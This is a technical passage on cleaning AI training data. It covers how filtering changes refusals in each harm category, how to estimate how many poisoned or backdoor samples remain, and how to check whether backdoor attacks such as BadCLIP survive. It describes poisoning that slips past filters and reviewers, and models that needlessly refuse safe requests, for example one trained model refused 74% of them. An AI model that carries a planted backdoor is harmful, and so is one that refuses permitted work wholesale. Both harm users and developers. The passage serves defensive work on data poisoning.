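Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 language models on different selections of text. For some models, they removed documents that a toxicity classifier scored above a cut-off. Models trained with stricter cut-offs generated less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity. The opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, gave the best results in every recognition test.

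The researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of the recognition task before testing it, but this did not make up for what was missing from pretraining. The smaller dataset doesn't explain the result, because a quality filter that removed more than half of the data improved recognition.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on a constant amount of clean text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Models trained with more of it recognised toxicity better but also wrote more toxic text. The researchers then applied a correction that shifts a model's internal vectors away from toxicity as it generates text. After this correction, models pretrained with a moderate share of 4chan text were less toxic than the model pretrained on clean text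 alone.

A toy experiment in the same study suggests why. When one kind of sequence was rare in the training data, a small model's representation of it overlapped more with its representations of unrelated sequences. Adjusting a rare concept would then disturb others too.

Both studies concern toxic web text in pretraining, whereas the self-harm examples are proper answers in a fine-tuning set. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) studied a more similar case in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They took Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which records which of two answers people preferred, and removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then trained three older models on the full and filtered versions.

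| Model | Unsafe requests refused, full data | Unsafe requests refused, filtered | Safe requests refused, full data | Safe requests refused, filtered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Large | 61.2% | 49.2% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.2% | 39.3% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 62.5% | 59.3% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

All three models refused fewer unsafe requests after filtering, and two also refused fewer safe ones. But the filter removed examples by identity term, not by harm category. The researchers also didn't train a model on data with the same number of examples removed at random, so some of the change may come from having less data.

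### Evidence that safety carries over between categories

If a model learns to refuse harmful requests in general, 3,800 violence examples might make up for some missing self-harm examples. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support for this. The researchers identified weights that a model relies on to produce harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had disabled the model's ability to refuse. Weights identified using malware requests alone also mattered for hate speech, physical harm and adult content.

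The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so the result doesn't contradict Longpre and colleagues, who found a loss of recognition. A model could become worse at recognising one kind of harm without becoming more willing to produce it.

However, Orgad and colleagues edited finished models and removed no training data. They also found that harmful generation was much easier to separate from other abilities in models that had already received safety training. That training presumably covered many kinds of harm, so a model trained with a gap in one category might not develop the same shared mechanism.

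Models also represent some information that is specific to one category of harm. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, computed a direction for harm in general and one for each of 11 categories, then subtracted the general part from each category's direction. Adding the remainder to a model's vectors for harmless requests sometimes made the model judge them harmful. The effect was largest for hate and adult content, smaller for physical harm (which included self-harm), and weak or absent in several other categories. Models didn't always refuse the requests they judged harmful. In one model, adding the hate direction raised the rate of harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time.

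Two training experiments show more directly that safety training carries over between types of harm. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) divided safety examples into global harms, which people recognise almost everywhere, and local harms, which depend on a particular culture. One model trained only on the local examples produced 71.1% fewer harmful answers, although the improvement was usually greater for local harms than for harms in general.

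The other experiment's results are more dramatic but harder to interpret. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. On three tests covering many other harms, unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, up from 2%. A model that refuses nearly everything will do well on any test of harmful requests, so it is unclear how much this one learned about harm.

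### How much balance matters

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of coverage. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus a small number of safety examples, chosen either at random or evenly across harm categories. A third set of safety examples was also spread evenly but contained only refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the average harmfulness of the models' answers on a scale from 0 to 4. Without any safety examples, the average was 2.37.

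| Safety examples added | Random | Even across categories | Even, refusals only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Balance helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference from 500 upwards. The total number of examples mattered far more. The invented dataset still has 9,170 safety examples after filtering, so these results suggest that replacing the removed self-harm examples would hardly change the model's average score. But the model could still do poorly on self-harm without this showing in the average, and the study doesn't report scores by category.

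None of these studies removed the safety examples for one harm category, kept the others unchanged and then measured refusals in each category. Until somebody does, a developer can't know whether 360 self-harm examples are enough. It is still reasonable to repair one small category, because this usually takes little work compared with the rest of the project.

### Dangerous knowledge and harmful tone

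Filtering clearly reduced models' knowledge of dual-use biology, but filtering out toxic text has helped less consistently. O'Brien and colleagues found that models Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered data did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Their explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. Being rude or agreeing to a bad request requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from many kinds of text. They add that a model may also need some experience of bad behaviour in order to avoid it.

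Rathi and Radford found something similar when they filtered out medical text. Their models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Filtering individual medical tokens made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, but filtering whole documents made it harder. They argue that a model can easily separate unfamiliar words from familiar ones, whereas toxic text often uses familiar words in a different way.

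A self-harm safety example probably teaches a model both the general habit of not helping someone hurt themselves and what to say to a person in distress. The habit may carry over from the 8,810 safety examples in the other categories, but those examples are less likely to teach the model what to say. A model trained on too few self-harm examples might therefore still refuse but give worse answers.

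### Separate cut-offs

The simplest fix is to lose fewer examples during removal. A separate cut-off for self-harm could reduce the loss there from 240 examples to 30, or 5%, the same rate as for violence.

The looser cut-off leaves more poisoned samples in the data. If it lowers recall in the category from 80% to 60%, 12 poisons remain there instead of 6, and the category has one poison for every 48 safety examples instead of one for every 60. Across the whole dataset, the number of leftover poisons rises from 45 to 51.

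Small categories also make the cut-off less certain. With 60 verified self-harm examples, a developer aiming for a 5% loss would set the cut-off at the third-highest score. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%, or 6 to 69 of the 600 examples. A separate cut-off is still better than one that removes 40%, but the developer should count how many examples it removes.

### Human review of small categories

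Reviewers can read a small category in full. The filter flagged 264 self-harm examples, of which 240 were clean. At a minute each, reading all 264 takes about four and a half hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the 240 clean examples return to the dataset and the developer doesn't need any new text.

Reading all 630 examples in the category, including those the filter kept, would take ten and a half hours and might also uncover the six leftover poisons. Doing the same for violence would take 70 hours. Reviewers may still miss clean-label poison.

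### New safety examples

If the removed examples can't safely return, a developer can write or generate replacements. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar in the final phase of pretraining, replacing the documents they removed with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models' behaviour more than filtering out discussion of badly behaved ones.

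Pham and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests worked better than other kinds of safe answers. They also tried choosing the examples closest to the centre of each category. With 100 examples, this gave a harmfulness score of 1.52, compared with 1.84 for randomly chosen ones, but with 1,000 it did slightly worse than random choice. A few typical examples are therefore a good start, and after that variety probably matters more.

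Generated examples can create gaps of their own. López-Ávila and colleagues had the model write its own refusals by adding an instruction to refuse, and then used WildGuard to check the results. With one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.88%) had no acceptable refusal. The usual practice is to drop such requests, although they may be the hardest and most useful ones. The researchers tried two ways of keeping them:

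- retrying up to four times with increasingly strong instructions, which left only 79 requests (0.20%) without a refusal;
- pairing each failed request with a neutral refusal that the model had written for something else.

López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that either method produced a better final model than the other, or than dropping the requests. The second method would suit self-harm requests badly, because a neutral refusal offers no help.

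The model trained on the more complete set refused 74% of safe requests. The researchers reduced this problem by adding harmless requests with ordinary answers to the training data. A version trained on the incomplete set needlessly refused 15.2% of safe requests when the added answers came from another dataset, and 5.2% when the model had written the answers itself and WildGuard had checked them.

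They also wrote harmless counterparts to harmful requests on the same subject. For self-harm, a counterpart might ask how to support a friend who is struggling. In the political data, adding these counterparts reduced needless refusals of similar requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, but also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 91.88% to 87.72%. A developer adding 240 self-harm refusals should also add some harmless questions about self-harm. The experiments covered only political persuasion, mostly with one model, so the right proportion of harmless requests for another category is unknown.

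### Caps on large categories

A cap limits how many examples any one category can contribute. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a related approach for a classifier that marks requests and answers as safe or unsafe. They started with 1,918,565 examples from public datasets and had a language model relabel each one. Where the new label differed from the old, they ran the model three more times. Experts checked the cases where all three runs agreed on a change, and the researchers marked the rest as borderline. This left 1,121,574 examples.

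They then sampled from the examples that had passed the checks to get roughly 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline. Within the nine risk types, they limited the most common ones and kept examples of rare ones, such as politically sensitive content. Balancing discarded 28% of the examples and left 811,897. The finished classifier did better on average than the larger ones it was compared with, but no test compared it with a version trained on unbalanced data, so it is unknown how much the balancing contributed.

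Capping category sizes can discard much of the data when the smallest category is very small. The safety data described in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) has eight categories, including illicit behaviour (30.2% of examples), self-harm (3.6%) and intellectual property (3.4%). Cutting every category to the size of the smallest would discard nearly 73% of the examples.

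In the invented dataset, the developer would have to discard 3,170 examples from the other categories to restore self-harm to its original 6% of the safety examples with caps alone. If the developer picked them at random and discarded leftover poisons at the same rate, this would also remove about 14 poisons. But the model would still train on only 360 self-harm examples, so a cap corrects the proportions without restoring coverage.

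### Repeating what is left

Repetition needs no new text. To give the 360 remaining self-harm examples the weight of 600, the developer can include every example once and two-thirds of them a second time, or multiply each example's influence in training by 600/360, about 1.67. The filter missed six poisons in this category, and unless somebody has found them, they get the same treatment:

6 × 600/360 = 10

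| Repair of the self-harm category (invented data) | Different safety examples | Weight of safety examples | Weight of poisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 360 | 360 | 6 |
| Repeat everything left | 360 | 600 | 10 |
| Add 240 new or reviewed examples | 600 | 600 | 6 |

Repeating the remaining examples in all five categories until each category regained its original weight would raise the weight of the leftover poisons from 45 to about 52. This would exceed a limit of 50, even though the data met that limit after filtering. Souly and colleagues counted separate documents, and a second copy of a poison may have less effect than a new one, but it is safer to assume that the effect is the same.

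Repeating the remaining examples also adds no variety. It makes most sense after people have read them, because the developer can then repeat only the verified ones. Otherwise it should be the last resort.

### Checking refusals in each category

After refilling the category, the developer should run the new examples through the same filter as the rest of the data and count each category again. The developer should then test a model trained on the result, measuring for each category how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless requests on the same subject. Both measurements are needed because the model that gave unsafe answers only 0.14% of the time would have looked excellent on the first alone.

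*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports refusals by category for models that handle images and text. After safety training, the models refused at high rates in every category, but in one test, most of the remaining failures involved harm to robots and property. Needless refusals can also be uneven. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on the full Helpful and Harmless dataset, the model refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people.

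Each category needs enough test requests. If a model refuses 45 of 50 harmful requests about self-harm, its true refusal rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%, so the test could easily miss a drop of ten points. With 270 refusals in 300 requests, the range narrows to between 86% and 93%. XSTest, the set of safe requests that López-Ávila and colleagues used, has only 250 requests. Even if they were spread evenly over 14 harm categories, each would have about 18.

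The refusal count also depends on how refusals are identified. Chehbouni and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but their models also produced such phrases when they couldn't interpret the question. For self-harm, someone should also read a sample of the answers, because a curt refusal and a kind answer that points to a helpline may both count as refusals.

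## Estimating how much poison is left

After cleaning a real dataset, a developer can only estimate how many poisoned examples the filter missed. For the invented dataset, the estimates can be checked against the true count. After filtering, and before the developer adds replacements, 45 of the dataset's 98,715 remaining examples are poisoned.

However many removed examples people read, a useful estimate of how much poison is left also needs information from outside those examples, or an assumption that takes its place. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for searches that pick out relevant documents, and the argument also applies to filters that pick out poison. If every example the filter kept were poisoned, the removed examples would look exactly the same, so an upper limit based on them alone would have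 to allow for that case.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to draw a random sample of the kept data and have people read it. If a share π of the data is poisoned, the chance that n random examples contain no poison is about

(1 − π)<sup>n</sup>

Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives the highest share that a clean sample leaves plausible:

π = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3 / n

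If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen examples and find no poison, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the data is poisoned, or about 99 examples in a dataset of 98,715. This estimate uses an approximation called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of examples read.

A clean result is quite likely even though 45 poisons remain. A sample of 3,000 would contain 1.4 of them on average, and about one sample in four would contain none. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) warns that reporting only the best estimate gives people an incentive to take small samples, since these are less likely to turn up anything embarrassing. A sample of 100 would be clean 96% of the time. The best estimate would then be zero, but the upper limit would be about 2,900 poisons.

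To show that at most k poisons remain among N examples, a developer needs a clean sample of about

N × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/(k + 1)</sup>)

| Most poisons that may remain | Examples to read, all clean | Time at a minute each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2,885 | 48 hours |
| 50 | 5,632 | 94 hours |
| 10 | about 23,500 | 392 hours |

Choosing examples more cleverly can't reduce these numbers by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum for the average number of examples any audit must read, even if it uses each result to decide what to read next. For the last row, that minimum is about 8,100 if the audit may wrongly pass a bad dataset 5% of the time and wrongly fail a clean one 5% of the time.

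That minimum applies when the poison could be anywhere. If the developer has good reason to think it is all on harmful topics, reviewers can draw the whole sample from the 9,170 safety examples and 45 poisons that remain there. A sample of 3,000 from these 9,215 examples would contain about 15 poisons, and finding 15 would suggest a total of about 46, with a 95% interval from about 29 to 70. This estimate is far more informative than one from a sample of the same size drawn from the whole dataset, but it excludes the 89,500 ordinary examples, where the kettle reviews would be. If reviewers also read 1,000 of those and found no poison, there could still be up to 268 poisons among the 89,500.

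The developer must finish the filter before anyone reads the sample. If reviewers find three poisoned examples and the developer adjusts the filter to catch them, the same sample will look clean the next time, whether or not the filter has become better at catching other poison. The old sample can still help with the redesign, but checking the new filter requires a fresh one.

An audit puts an upper limit on the number of poisons left, but calculating recall also requires the number removed. Suppose reviewers have read every removed example and confirmed 455 poisons. If an audit of 3,000 remaining examples finds none, at most 99 poisons are left, so recall is at least 455 / (455 + 99), or 82%. If reviewers have read only 300 of the 1,285 removed examples and found 106 poisons, the number removed is also uncertain, and the lower bound on recall drops to about 76%. The true recall is 91% in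 both cases.

### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have used this kind of audit for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document among millions, and software sets aside most of the documents as irrelevant without anyone reading them. The elusion test samples those documents to estimate elusion, the share of them that is relevant. Elusion corresponds to residual contamination.

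One of several mistakes to avoid from legal review is relying on a sample of 2,399. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number in the field. It is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points, but that margin is useless when the target is rare. In the invented dataset, 2 points is nearly 2,000 examples in either direction, and only 45 are poisoned.

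Grossman and Cormack (2020) point out in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that a low elusion rate can also be meaningless. If 1% of the documents are relevant, a search that finds none of them has an elusion rate of 1%. Similarly, the invented dataset was 99.5% clean before anyone filtered it. Grossman and Cormack recommend comparing the number of relevant documents missed with the number found.

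They also give a limit of 0.23% for a clean sample of 1,600, while the rule of three gives 0.19%. The higher figure comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Either limit is acceptable, but a report should state which one it uses.

Another mistake is to sample only the documents that nobody has read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented case with 5 million documents, of which reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, leaving 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, for a recall of 76%. But samples of the reviewed documents show that 25,000 of those marked relevant are irrelevant and 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are relevant, so the true recall is 37%. The article also cites a real comparison by the law firm Redgrave, in which a search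 had 100% recall according to an elusion sample and 64% according to a blind review of documents from the whole collection.

The same thing can happen in data cleaning when people review flagged examples and return some of them. If they returned 100 poisoned examples by mistake, a sample drawn only from examples the filter never flagged would miss all of them. The audit should therefore cover the final dataset, including anything reviewers returned or the developer added.

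### Planting known poisons

A developer can also measure recall directly by planting poisons before running the filter. Suppose the developer plants 100, lists them in a separate file, and finds that the filter catches 91. The estimated recall is 91%, with a 95% interval from about 84% to 95%. If people have confirmed 455 real poisons in the removed pile, the original total was about 455 / 0.91, or 500, so about 45 real poisons remain in the training data. Using the ends of the interval instead gives 24 and 87. The developer then uses the list to delete the nine planted poisons that the filter missed.

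Nearly all poisoning research measures recall this way, including Han and colleagues' tests of SAGE. Graf and colleagues did much the same with their poisoned comments, and also checked that the planted text had little effect on the result. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments.

The estimate applies only to the kind of poison planted. Graf and colleagues tested having a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed poison made of unnatural strings or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning. A developer who had planted only those first two kinds would have wrongly concluded that rewriting solves the problem. Similarly, a developer who catches 91 of 100 openly harmful answers can't use that result to estimate how much clean-label poison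 remains.

Even for one kind of poison, the interval of 84% to 95% may be too narrow, because it assumes that the filter catches or misses each poison independently. Poisons from one attack resemble each other, so a filter may catch most of them or only a few. In 20 runs on Han and colleagues' larger image collection, SAGE found an average of 126 out of 250 poisons, with a standard deviation of 38.5. If it had caught each poison independently, the standard deviation would have been about 8. A developer should therefore plant several small batches that differ in wording, trigger and topic, and report the recall for each.

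Planting poisons can also change how the filter behaves. Planting 100 in the invented dataset would raise the total from 500 to 600, and a filter that detects clusters may detect a larger cluster more easily. Planting fewer at a time and repeating the test reduces this effect.

If the developer repairs flagged examples instead of deleting them, any failed repairs leave poison in the dataset. In their work on sensor data, Mithsara and colleagues count both failed repairs and clean samples that the repair step altered by mistake. Suppose a developer repaired the 1,285 flagged examples in the invented dataset, failed on 5% of the 455 poisons, and spoiled 2% of the 830 clean ones. That would add about 23 failed repairs and 17 spoiled examples to the 45 poisons that the filter missed, for a total of about 85 bad examples.

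### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and lets them go. If a fifth of a later catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

With poison, two detectors take the place of the two catches. Suppose the first finds 300 confirmed poisons and the second finds 250, and 200 of these are the same. The first detector found 200 of the second one's 250, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all poisons, there are 300 / 0.8, or 375, in total. In general, for detectors that find n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> poisons with m in common, the estimate is

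N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m

Together, the two detectors found 350 different poisoned samples, and an estimated 25 remain. The method doesn't require planting poison in the data, so it is useful when nobody knows what the attack looks like.

However, the estimate assumes that the second detector is equally likely to find a poison whether or not the first one found it. Suppose the dataset really has 500 poisons, of which 375 are openly harmful and 125 are clean-label. The first detector catches 80% of the harmful ones and the second independently catches two-thirds of them, but both miss every clean-label sample. The first detector then finds 300 poisons, the second finds 250, and 200 of these are found by both. The estimated total is still 375, but 150 poisons remain undetected instead of 25. The usual 95% interval, about 361 to 388, would be narrow but exclude the true total of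 500, because it covers only the poisons that at least one detector had some chance of catching.

The estimate can also be too high. If one detector checked wording and the other checked gradients, they might find 300 and 250 poisoned samples with only 100 in common, and the formula would give a total of 750. Detectors this different work well together for removing poison, but they don't give a reliable count of it.

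People also have to confirm which flagged examples are poisons before using the formula. The two independent filters combined earlier each flagged 455 poisons and 830 clean examples, with 414 poisons and 7 clean examples flagged by both. Using only the confirmed poisons, the formula gives 455 × 455 / 414, or about 500, which is correct. Using everything flagged, it gives 1,285 × 1,285 / 421, or about 3,900.

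Given these problems, capture-recapture is most useful as a warning. If two quite different detectors find few of the same poisoned samples, many others probably remain. Close agreement doesn't show that few remain, because both detectors may miss the same kinds of poison.

### Correcting a classifier's count

A developer could run a second classifier over all the kept data and count what it flags, but the count would include false alarms and leave out missed poisons. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They often use the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. If a classifier has recall r and flags a share f of clean examples, and a share π of the data is poisoned, the share it flags is

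q = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of poisons and flags 0.2% of clean examples. In the invented dataset, it would flag 36 of the 45 poisons and about 197 clean examples, a total of 233, or 0.236% of the data. The estimator gives (0.00236 − 0.002) / (0.8 − 0.002), or 0.045%, which is 45 poisons. The uncorrected count of 233 is more than five times the true number.

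The correction works here only because the false alarm rate is known exactly. With r still at 80%, small errors in f change the answer completely:

| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated poisons left |
|---:|---:|
| 0.15% | 106 |
| 0.20% | 45 |
| 0.25% | −17 |

Measuring the rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 31,000 verified clean examples. It would be simpler to use that verification effort for an audit.

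Medical surveys have the same difficulty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the estimator often gives a prevalence below zero, and that the usual confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the test's error rates.

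AI researchers have begun to use the estimator for language models that grade other models' answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. They also recommend dividing the verified examples unevenly between the two classes to make the interval as narrow as possible. When poison is rare, most verified examples should be clean, because the false alarm rate then affects the estimate most.

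A weak judge makes the estimate much less certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance grows with 1 / (r − f)<sup>2</sup>, so it becomes 16 times as large if r − f falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The paper also warns of large errors when a judge's error rates differ between the verified examples and the data it is used on. Such a difference is likely with poison, since a judge tested on openly harmful answers may have a recall close to zero on clean-label samples.

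The estimator is more useful where poison is common, as it is among the removed examples. A judge with 90% recall and a 30% false alarm rate would flag about 660 of the 1,285 removed examples, and the correction would reduce this to about 455, the true number. An error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate would change that estimate by only about 14.

### When reviewers overlook poison

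All four methods depend on people recognising poison when they read it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's main results assume that reviewers make no mistakes, although they also offer a version for reviewers who miss some items, provided the developer knows the smallest share that they will recognise. If reviewers recognise a share s of the poisons they read, the upper limit from a clean sample has to be divided by s:

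π ≈ 3 / (s × n)

| Share of poisons recognised | Upper limit after a clean sample of 3,000 | Chance of a clean result with 45 poisons left |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 99 | 25% |
| 90% | 109 | 29% |
| 70% | 141 | 38% |
| 14% | 704 | 83% |

The 70% comes from Grossman and Cormack, who consider it about the most one can expect from a competent reviewer looking for relevant legal documents. The 14% is roughly how often the annotators recruited by Zeng and colleagues recognised altered images whose labels were correct. At that rate, the audit couldn't rule out that the invented dataset had more poisons left after cleaning than it had before.

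Overlooked poison also distorts the other estimates. If reviewers recognised only 70% of the poisons the two detectors found, the counts of 300, 250 and 200 would become 210, 175 and 140, and the capture-recapture estimate would fall from 375 to about 263. With planted poisons, the developer would confirm fewer than 455 removed poisons and so underestimate the number left. With Rogan-Gladen, some of the "clean" examples used to measure the false alarm rate would be poisoned, and correct alarms on them would count as false alarms.

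Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged 9% of clean examples, as those annotators did, a sample of 3,000 would yield about 270 false alarms and one or two real poisons. A second reviewer should therefore check every flagged example before it counts toward an estimate.

A developer can measure how much reviewers overlook by mixing known poisons into the examples they read. If reviewers recognise 45 of 50, then s, the share of poisons they catch, is about 90% for that kind of poison. Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling the samples from different piles together and not telling reviewers which pile an example came from, because knowing this affects their judgement. A reviewer who believes that a filter has already passed an example may read it less carefully.

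Reviewers' error rates also vary between groups of examples. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machinery, applies the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to each group of alarms. It assumes that reviewers wrongly confirm 5% to 10% of alarms in the easy groups and 15% to 30% in a group with many hard cases. In a blind test on the hardest cases, the rate was 58%. Examples that a poison filter scores as borderline are probably harder for people too, so an error rate measured on obvious examples will be too low for borderline ones.

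### Separate samples for small categories

A random sample of the whole dataset reveals very little about a small harm category. The privacy category has 370 examples left, 10 of them poisoned, so a random sample of 3,000 from all 98,715 examples would include about 11 from that category. Even if all 11 were clean, up to 24% of the category could still be poisoned.

The number of examples needed to rule out a given share of poison depends only weakly on a category's size. To show that less than 1% of the violence category is poisoned, reviewers would have to read 282 of its 3,810 examples and find them all clean. For privacy, they would have to read 195 of 370. These figures give 95% confidence for each category separately. For 95% confidence that all five limits hold at once, the developer can allow each a 1% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises the sample sizes to 424 and 253.

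If reviewers have to read more than half of a category, they may as well read all of it. Reading all 370 privacy examples would take about six hours, and the result would have no sampling error.

The other methods need separate figures for each category too. Measuring a recall of around 50%, as in the privacy category, to within 10 percentage points takes nearly 100 planted poisons in that category alone. Capture-recapture estimates become unstable when the detectors find few poisons in a category. If two detectors found six and five privacy poisons with three in common, the estimate would be 10, but with two in common it would be 15.

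## Training on the cleaned data to see whether the attack survives

Suppose the estimate is right and 45 poisoned samples remain in the invented dataset. To find out whether they can still do damage, the developer has to train a model on the cleaned data and test it. The filter's recall does not always predict the result. GraCeFul missed 39 poisoned samples in one test and still brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%. In another experiment, described below, a filter caught 91% of the poison, but the attack worked as well as before.

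### Four versions of the dataset

A single model trained on the cleaned data proves little, because a low ASR might have nothing to do with the filter. The developer should train the same model with the same settings on four versions of the data:

- the uncleaned data, to confirm that the attack works at all;
- the cleaned data;
- the data with the same number of examples removed at random, because having less data can change the ASR by itself;
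- the data with every known poison removed and nothing else, which shows what a perfect filter would achieve.

For the invented dataset, the random version would lose 1,285 examples, about six of them poisoned, and the last version would lose exactly 500. Any replacement safety examples the developer has written should go into all four versions, or the comparison will mix their effect with the filter's.

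Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so the developer should train each version with several seeds. *TraceGuard*, which presents a filter for captioned images, reports this test for three backdoors with three seeds each. The table shows the average ASR and its standard deviation.

| Removed from the data | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
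|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 34.4% ± 12.5 | 67.2% ± 3.5 | 88.7% ± 3.2 |
| Same number at random | 28.4% ± 22.4 | 57.5% ± 2.6 | 88.8% ± 1.8 |
| Pairs chosen by TraceGuard | 1.6% ± 0.3 | 0.1% ± 0.0 | 4.2% ± 1.9 |
| Every poison | 1.3% ± 0.1 | 0.1% ± 0.0 | 5.6% ± 1.1 |

Random removal lowered BadCLIP's attack success rate by almost ten points, so a filter that lowered it by the same amount would be no better than chance. With the Text-Guided Backdoor, the results of random removal varied so much that one lucky run could have looked like a successful defence. In the last row, where no poison was left, 5.6% of attempts still counted as successes in the BadCLIP++ test, so the 4.2% after TraceGuard is not evidence of leftover poison.

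The number of test requests also limits what a low ASR can show. If an attack fails in all of 50 attempts, the true ASR could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

Ordinary performance needs the same comparison. On BadCLIP++, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.5% after TraceGuard and to 94.1% when the researchers deleted only the poison, so the loss of clean data does not seem to explain the drop. Some defences stop an attack by ruining the model. Against an attack called VL-Trojan, a training method named RobustIT cut the ASR by 96.6 points but also cut ordinary performance by 92.4 points, while TraceGuard cut the ASR by 96.1 points and ordinary performance by only 1.2.

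The fourth version requires a list of the poisoned samples, and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) requires knowing what the attack does. Someone facing an unknown attack has neither, so they can run the full test only on an attack they planted themselves. They must then leave the planted samples out of the final model's training data.

### How TraceGuard chooses what to remove

TraceGuard is based on the idea that a few poisoned samples can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. Such samples therefore tend to have something in common, such as a repeated phrase or the same mismatch between pictures and captions. To look for these patterns without training a model on the suspect data, the filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into vectors.

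One of its measures takes a pair i, finds the ten pairs with the most similar pictures, and averages the similarity between their captions and the caption of i:

S<sub>i</sub> = (1/10) Σ<sub>j</sub> cos(t<sub>i</sub>, t<sub>j</sub>)

Here t<sub>i</sub> and t<sub>j</sub> are the caption vectors. If a picture of a duck has the caption "a blue teapot", its neighbours will mostly have captions about ducks, and S<sub>i</sub> will be low. A second measure swaps the roles of pictures and captions. Two more compare the neighbourhoods in other ways. A fifth measures how common the caption's most repeated phrase is in the whole dataset, and the last tests whether deleting a phrase would make the caption fit better.

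TraceGuard combines the six measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in the top 10%. It picks one ranking to work from and tries removing various shares of it, from 1% to 70%. For each share p, it computes c, the average count among the pairs it would remove minus the average among the rest. It considers only shares where c is at least 1, and chooses the one with the highest value of

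p(c − 2)

In the invented example below, it would choose 5%. The overall average count is 0.5, because each of the five rankings has a tenth of the pairs in its top 10%.

| Share removed (p) | Average count, removed | Average count, kept | c | p(c − 2) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 4 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.22 | 2.78 | 0.078 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.13 | 1.88 | −0.025 |

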